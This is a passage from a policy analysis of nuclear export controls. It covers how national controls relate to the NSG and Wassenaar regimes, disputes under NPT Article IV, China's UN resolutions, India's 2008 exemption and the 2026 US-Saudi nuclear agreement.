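National controls can also damage the regimes they are meant to supplement. Bromley and Maletta argue in their SIPRI backgrounder that controls adopted outside the regimes disrupt the shared work of assessing technology, exchanging information and coordinating rules. For example, refusing a 3D printer export under a purely national control does not trigger the NSG's system of denial notices and consultation.

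Another risk is that other governments will see the controls as a trade weapon. The regimes' lists apply to all destinations and rest on a shared security purpose. SIPRI contrasts this with recent American and Chinese controls on semiconductors and critical minerals, which both governments have used in wider trade disputes. The printer entries formally apply to all destinations, but American officials presume that licences for China will be refused. A Chinese diplomat could fairly ask whether the purpose is to prevent proliferation or to hold back a competitor. The best answer would be to publish the technical case for each entry, which would take little effort.

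So far, the national controls have depended on the regimes more than they have replaced them. According to SIPRI, governments used Wassenaar to discuss controls on printers, semiconductors and quantum computers before adopting them at home. If specialists stopped meeting there, like-minded governments would find it harder to write matching control-list entries. It is therefore worrying that, according to a report cited by SIPRI, the US Commerce Department restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced contacts with foreign governments in March 2025.

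### No known use for a nuclear item

No group of governments is publicly known to have used this route for a specifically nuclear item. The EU's 2025 update did not change Category 0, which contains nuclear materials, facilities and equipment. The British notice lists 17 entries moved from the national list and six new ones. They cover semiconductors, quantum technology, metal printers, coatings and metal powders. Metal printers come closest to a nuclear item, since they might be used to make nuclear components. But according to the reason codes reproduced in *Classification Details*, the United States controls them for national security, regional stability and anti-terrorism reasons, not for nuclear non-proliferation.

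This means nobody has tested whether the coordinated approach works for nuclear goods, though it does not rule out a purely national control on them by a single government. There has been less need to try the approach because the NSG has kept amending its nuclear entries. It would also be harder, since states adopting a new entry for a trigger-list item would have to agree on safeguards conditions as well as a technical description.

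### Replacing the regimes or working around the deadlock

Some specialists would prefer a new organisation. Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein proposed a modern successor to COCOM, the group through which Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War (China-US Focus describes their article, "CoCom's daughter?"). Stewart (2023) argued for a new multilateral trade review regime in *Export Controls in an Era of Strategic Competition*. Others have suggested a small group built around the G7, with members such as South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands.

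COCOM, a group of seventeen countries with similar aims, offers a nuclear precedent. It kept an atomic energy list, which passed to the NSG when COCOM closed (NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*). The countries could run such a list because their adversary was not a member. A new group of this kind could decide faster and share intelligence more freely than the NSG.

But much of the NSG's value comes from rival suppliers agreeing on the same conditions of sale. A smaller group could not impose its conditions on Russian or Chinese reactor exports. Many countries' laws also refer to the existing lists. CSIS reports that European governments are wary of a body that might appear to target China, and Brockmann adds that critics of the regimes often confuse non-proliferation with strategic competition. A new group might suit controls on advanced chips, where the aim is to slow a particular rival, but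 it would be a poor substitute for the NSG.

A more modest plan is for governments to adopt matching national entries and then bring them back to the regimes. The September 2024 BIS rule already includes a duty to seek multilateral adoption later. Governments could strengthen this approach by using one text, submitting it jointly and setting a date to review it. They would also have better evidence, because nobody can say before a control exists how many sales it would affect or which buyers would cause concern. After two years of licensing, governments could report the number of applications and refusals, and whether any buyers had links to a nuclear programme.

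That evidence might persuade a hesitant government, but not one that objects for political reasons. If the objection continued, the national entry could become permanent by default. A fixed review date would at least make each government decide whether the control was still worth keeping without the suppliers that had not adopted it.

The remaining option is to protect technical work from political disputes. The NSG partly did this in 2022, when it corrected its rotor-tooling entries despite the dispute over a public statement. Brockmann points out that Wassenaar avoids such disputes because its chair issues a statement without consensus on the text. The NSG could do the same. *Reforming export control regimes* also favours changes within the existing groups, including regular reviews and earlier assessment of new technologies.

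Separating the two kinds of work would leave the veto in place, because members must still adopt whatever the experts draft. The separation would be more useful if the experts could record that a text was technically complete before the Plenary considered it. Governments that wanted to act could then use that text, and everyone would know whether the remaining objection was about engineering or politics. However, a government determined to block the control might object in the experts' meeting instead. Members would also have to relax their confidentiality rules enough to release the text.

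## Disputes over fairness and exceptions among suppliers

Diverted goods often pass through countries that had no part in writing the control lists, so suppliers need those countries' help. Many of those governments think the lists are unfair, objecting that a small group of exporters restricts a right the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gives them but relaxes its rules for favoured partners such as India and Saudi Arabia.

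### The right in Article IV

Article IV of the NPT gives every party an "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination". Parties also promise to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for those purposes, with particular attention to developing countries.

The Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of about 120 mostly developing countries, argues that export controls break the bargain behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Non-nuclear-weapon states gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, they expected access to technology, and disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states. The treaty's only condition for supply is IAEA safeguards, which parties must apply without hampering economic development. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has since added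 conditions that most NPT parties had no chance to negotiate. A country can keep all its treaty promises and still lose a purchase because a foreign official has doubts about the buyer. It cannot join the NSG to change the rules unless every existing member agrees to admit it.

Some governments object to the Additional Protocol, which the treaty does not require. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) reports that Egypt rejects making the protocol a condition of cooperation. Brazil, an NSG member, says the protocol is an unnecessary burden when the nuclear-weapon states have done too little to disarm.

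The United States replies that Article IV does not give states an unconditional right to receive technology, and that suppliers may judge whether a sale fits the treaty's aims. The article's wording partly supports this view, because it ties the right to the treaty's ban on helping others acquire nuclear weapons. France once argued that the right covers only non-sensitive items, but added that the NSG's rules on ordinary equipment might be too strict. Article IV does not oblige a supplier to approve any particular sale, but refusing nearly all sales would be hard to reconcile with its promise of the fullest possible exchange.

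### Four resolutions at the United Nations

China has taken the complaint to the UN General Assembly through a series of resolutions on international cooperation on peaceful uses. The resolutions express concern about "undue" restrictions on trade in goods and technology for peaceful purposes.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 |
| 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 |
| 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 |

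Support grew by 27 votes in three years. Most of the net gain came from higher turnout, since 19 more countries took part while abstentions fell by eight. The number of opponents stayed at 53, but they were not always the same countries, since Argentina abstained in 2022 and voted against in 2024.

The votes partly reflect Chinese diplomacy. In September 2024 China and 53 African countries committed in a joint declaration to support the next resolution. But some supporters are suppliers themselves. According to Maletta and colleagues, NSG members Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and South Africa voted for all three resolutions, and Brazil joined them in 2024 after abstaining in 2022.

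China's demands for change became milder as its support grew. The 2022 resolution called for export control groups to be open to all states, while the 2024 text called only for them to be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates". China also stopped calling for a UN working group to promote peaceful uses. *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, had praised the NSG's "active role" in preventing proliferation, and China has not left the group.

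The General Assembly adopted a fourth resolution on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. In *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman linked the resolution to rapid progress in AI and a widening technology gap between rich and poor countries. He criticised the abuse of export controls and said the resolution had passed with a high number of votes, but did not give the count.

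### How often suppliers refuse

Suppliers answer that they refuse very few requests. The NSG's own history says that few NPT parties have been refused listed items, but the NSG does not collect or publish figures that would let outsiders check this.

The EU reports that its members refused 813 licences for dual-use exports in 2022, worth 0.04 per cent of all EU goods exports to the rest of the world. That percentage does not show that refusals are rare, because the total covers all goods, not only dual-use ones. The share of licence applications refused would be more useful to buyers. If exporters had made 20,000 applications, 813 refusals would be about 4 per cent, and with 80,000 it would be about 1 per cent. Neither figure would include sales that exporters abandoned because they expected a refusal or a long delay. The EU also does not report how many refusals concerned nuclear items.

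Research on nuclear power gives the suppliers better support. Maletta and colleagues cite several studies of why national programmes succeed or fail. These mostly point to domestic politics, economics and shocks such as nuclear accidents, and tend not to highlight export controls. The evidence is useful for reactors but does not show how controls affect factories that want to buy machine tools.

Suppliers also argue that predictable rules help trade. A shared list lets a company know in advance which goods need a licence, and government assurances can make an exporter more willing to sell. Some officials in countries that recently adopted controls report that trade in advanced goods increased afterwards, and studies of trade data have found a similar correlation. But increased trade may lead to controls, rather than the reverse, since a country that trades more in advanced goods has more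 reason to control them.

### When the controls reach ordinary industry

The dispute is sharper over controls on tools with many ordinary uses. A government that wants a reactor pump can meet the main condition by accepting safeguards on its nuclear material, but there is no equivalent way for a factory to qualify for a five-axis milling machine, because the decision depends largely on a licensing officer's judgment of the buyer.

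A mistaken refusal also harms people with no connection to nuclear energy. A company might be unable to buy a printer it needs for medical implants, or a repair shop a machine for turbine blades. AI models have even more users, and the American order of June 2026 led Anthropic to disable two models for all of them.

The legal objection is weaker for these tools because Article IV of the NPT concerns nuclear energy. It does not give anyone a general right to buy printers or use foreign AI models, so an implant maker cannot rely on it to demand a printer. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons contain similar promises, but only for their own fields. China's resolutions bring the three treaties together and refer to peaceful uses more generally. The 2024 China–Africa declaration went further and described peaceful use of technology as "an inalienable right conferred by international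 law on all countries".

Suppliers therefore have a good legal answer, but their political position is harder to defend. Several governments and commentators say that China's real target is American controls on semiconductors and quantum computers. They may be right, but American officials have described export controls as a way to stay ahead in important technologies. That gives developing countries reason to suspect the same motive behind a nuclear control on printers or AI, especially one adopted without full consensus.

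### The exemption for India

In September 2008, the NSG exempted India from its requirement for safeguards on all nuclear material. India was still outside the NPT and had tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. The United States wanted to sell India reactors and build a closer partnership, and it persuaded hesitant members to allow nuclear exports to India's safeguarded civilian facilities.

In return, India promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards by 2014, conclude an Additional Protocol, keep its voluntary moratorium on testing and bring its export controls into line with the NSG's. Supporters argued that this would bring more of India's nuclear industry under inspection than isolation had.

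Critics answered that India could keep eight power reactors outside safeguards and use imported uranium in the others, leaving more of its own uranium for weapons. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington advocacy group, says critics also regard India's Additional Protocol as a weak version of the model text. It notes that no American company has sold India a reactor since the two countries completed their agreement in 2008.

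India's exemption made the NSG's rules harder to defend to countries that had given up nuclear weapons. They had accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material as a condition of trade, while India gained much of the same trade and kept its weapons. Pakistan has long complained that India receives special treatment. China, which sponsored the UN resolutions, has also relied on a disputed exception. It has supplied reactors to Pakistan since joining the NSG in 2004, arguing that an earlier agreement covered them.

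### The agreement with Saudi Arabia

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a civil nuclear cooperation agreement in July 2026. President Trump sent it to Congress in August, and it will enter into force after a 90-day review unless Congress blocks it. On 3 December, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) forecast that the agreement would enter into force later that month.

The US-Saudi nuclear agreement allows enrichment in Saudi Arabia only after a two-year joint study and with both governments' written consent. Enrichment would be limited to 5 per cent uranium-235, which is enough for most power reactors, but the limit could rise to 20 per cent after another study. Trump denied reports that the deal allows enrichment (Dalton, 2026, *US Signs Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*). The published text sets out how enrichment could be approved but does not yet authorise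 a plant.

Under the NSG's 2011 rule, a country receiving enrichment equipment or technology should have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The rule also allows exports if, "pending this", the recipient "is implementing appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA", which can include "a regional accounting and control arrangement for nuclear materials" approved by the IAEA's board. NSG members apparently wrote this alternative for Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other's nuclear material but have not adopted Additional Protocols.

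Saudi Arabia has a comprehensive safeguards agreement but has refused the Additional Protocol. Its nuclear deal with the United States instead includes a bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would carry out once its board approved it. Inspectors could enter sites used for American-Saudi cooperation at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already there. The Arms Control Association finds that they would have no clear right to visit undeclared sites elsewhere in the country. A secret workshop or enrichment plant would most likely be at such a site.

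| | India, 2008 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who agreed to it | All NSG members | The United States and Saudi Arabia |
| Recipient's status | Outside the NPT, with nuclear weapons | NPT party without nuclear weapons |
| NSG condition at issue | Safeguards on all nuclear material | An Additional Protocol before enrichment exports |
| What the recipient offered | Safeguards on civilian facilities it selected, and its own version of the protocol | Extra IAEA checks at sites used for cooperation with the United States |
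| Position in early December 2026 | In effect | Agreement not yet in force, and no enrichment export authorised |

US Energy Secretary Chris Wright says the deal upholds the highest standards of nuclear safety and non-proliferation, and the administration considers the bilateral safeguards an adequate substitute for the protocol. The US Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) presents the two agreements as the basis for a partnership worth billions of dollars over several decades. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argues that other countries could work with Saudi Arabia if the United States did not, according to MEES, an energy publication. American involvement would at least give Washington some influence over the programme.

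Rubio's argument is more convincing for reactors than for enrichment. Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies have been competing to build Saudi Arabia's first power reactors. But neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, and both are NSG members that should follow the 2011 rule. Russia also sells fuel for the reactors it builds, so it has a commercial reason to discourage customers from making their own.

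The United States could defend the deal under the 2011 rule by arguing that the bilateral agreement is an "appropriate" arrangement made in cooperation with the IAEA. But the rule's phrase "pending this" suggests a temporary arrangement for a country that is moving towards the protocol, and Saudi Arabia has shown no sign of doing so. The bilateral agreement also covers only selected sites, whereas the system in Argentina and Brazil covers all their nuclear material. The unclassified assessment sent to Congress does not explain how the deal fits the NSG's guidelines.

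The Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker* (2026) argues that the United States risks weakening a rule it spent years persuading others to adopt. The warning is fair, but the United States would depart from the rule only if it authorised an enrichment export. It could still insist on the protocol before then, and Congress could make the protocol a condition of any export.

If Saudi Arabia gets an enrichment plant without an Additional Protocol, other countries may ask for the same terms. The United Arab Emirates would have good grounds to ask to renegotiate its 2009 agreement with the United States. It gave up enrichment and reprocessing in that agreement, which also promises it terms no less favourable than those of other non-nuclear-weapon states in the Middle East.

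### The 2026 treaty review conference

NPT parties met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and failed to agree on a final document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. Export controls were one source of disagreement. The EU said in *11th Review Conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2026) that it had wanted clear language on the essential role of export controls "without mentioning undue restraints". Its complaint suggests that the draft included developing countries' objection to such restraints.

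The last wording on export controls that all NPT parties accepted dates from 2010. It encourages them to use "multilaterally negotiated and agreed guidelines" when they write their own controls. NSG members take this as support for their guidelines, but the text does not name the NSG, and critics can reply that the group's 48 governments do not speak for all the treaty's parties.

The Arms Control Association noted that the conference also did not address AI's link to nuclear weapons. Elsewhere at the UN, governments have focused on who controls existing weapons. A resolution reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) demands human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. A General Assembly committee approved it in 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution does not cover exporting AI models or using them to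 design nuclear equipment.

### Outreach, adherence and a wider forum

Outreach works best with governments that are willing to control exports but lack the staff or expertise. NSG representatives visit non-members and explain changes to the lists, while the EU funds training. In 2015 the NSG's chair reported that 79 UN members had adopted nuclear control lists. If that total included all 48 NSG members, 31 non-members had also adopted lists, at least on paper. Saudi Arabia could be an early test of further outreach because, according to the American assessment, it still lacks comprehensive export controls.

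Training will not satisfy a government that objects to the rules themselves. Suppliers could answer that complaint better by publishing how many licence applications they receive for each type of item, how many they refuse and how long decisions take. They would have to withhold details that identified a buyer or an intelligence source. If the figures showed few refusals but long delays, suppliers would know to speed up decisions.

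Voluntary adherence to the NSG's guidelines does not require political agreement. Jordan, Namibia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates have all declared adherence, yet consistently voted for China's resolutions. But adherents take on the burden of compliance without a vote on the control lists. More countries might adhere, and take the commitment seriously, if NSG members invited adherents' technical experts to comment on draft entries and offered faster licensing to adherents with effective controls.

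A wider forum could give developing countries a say, but would probably be worse at writing technical entries. Maletta and colleagues expect that a UN body working by consensus would struggle to assess new technology in time. Majority voting would be quicker, but the outvoted governments might include the main suppliers, who could ignore the result. AI would be an especially difficult subject to start with. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that in November a UN committee approved a text affirming the UN's role in discussing non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions.

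A forum without power over the lists would be more realistic. In 2022 several governments started the Sustained Dialogue on Peaceful Uses, which brings officials together with companies and development specialists. They could use it to examine particular failed projects and find out whether the cause was a licence refusal, a slow reply or a lack of money. Disputes over American chip controls could stay at the World Trade Organization, where China has already challenged those controls.
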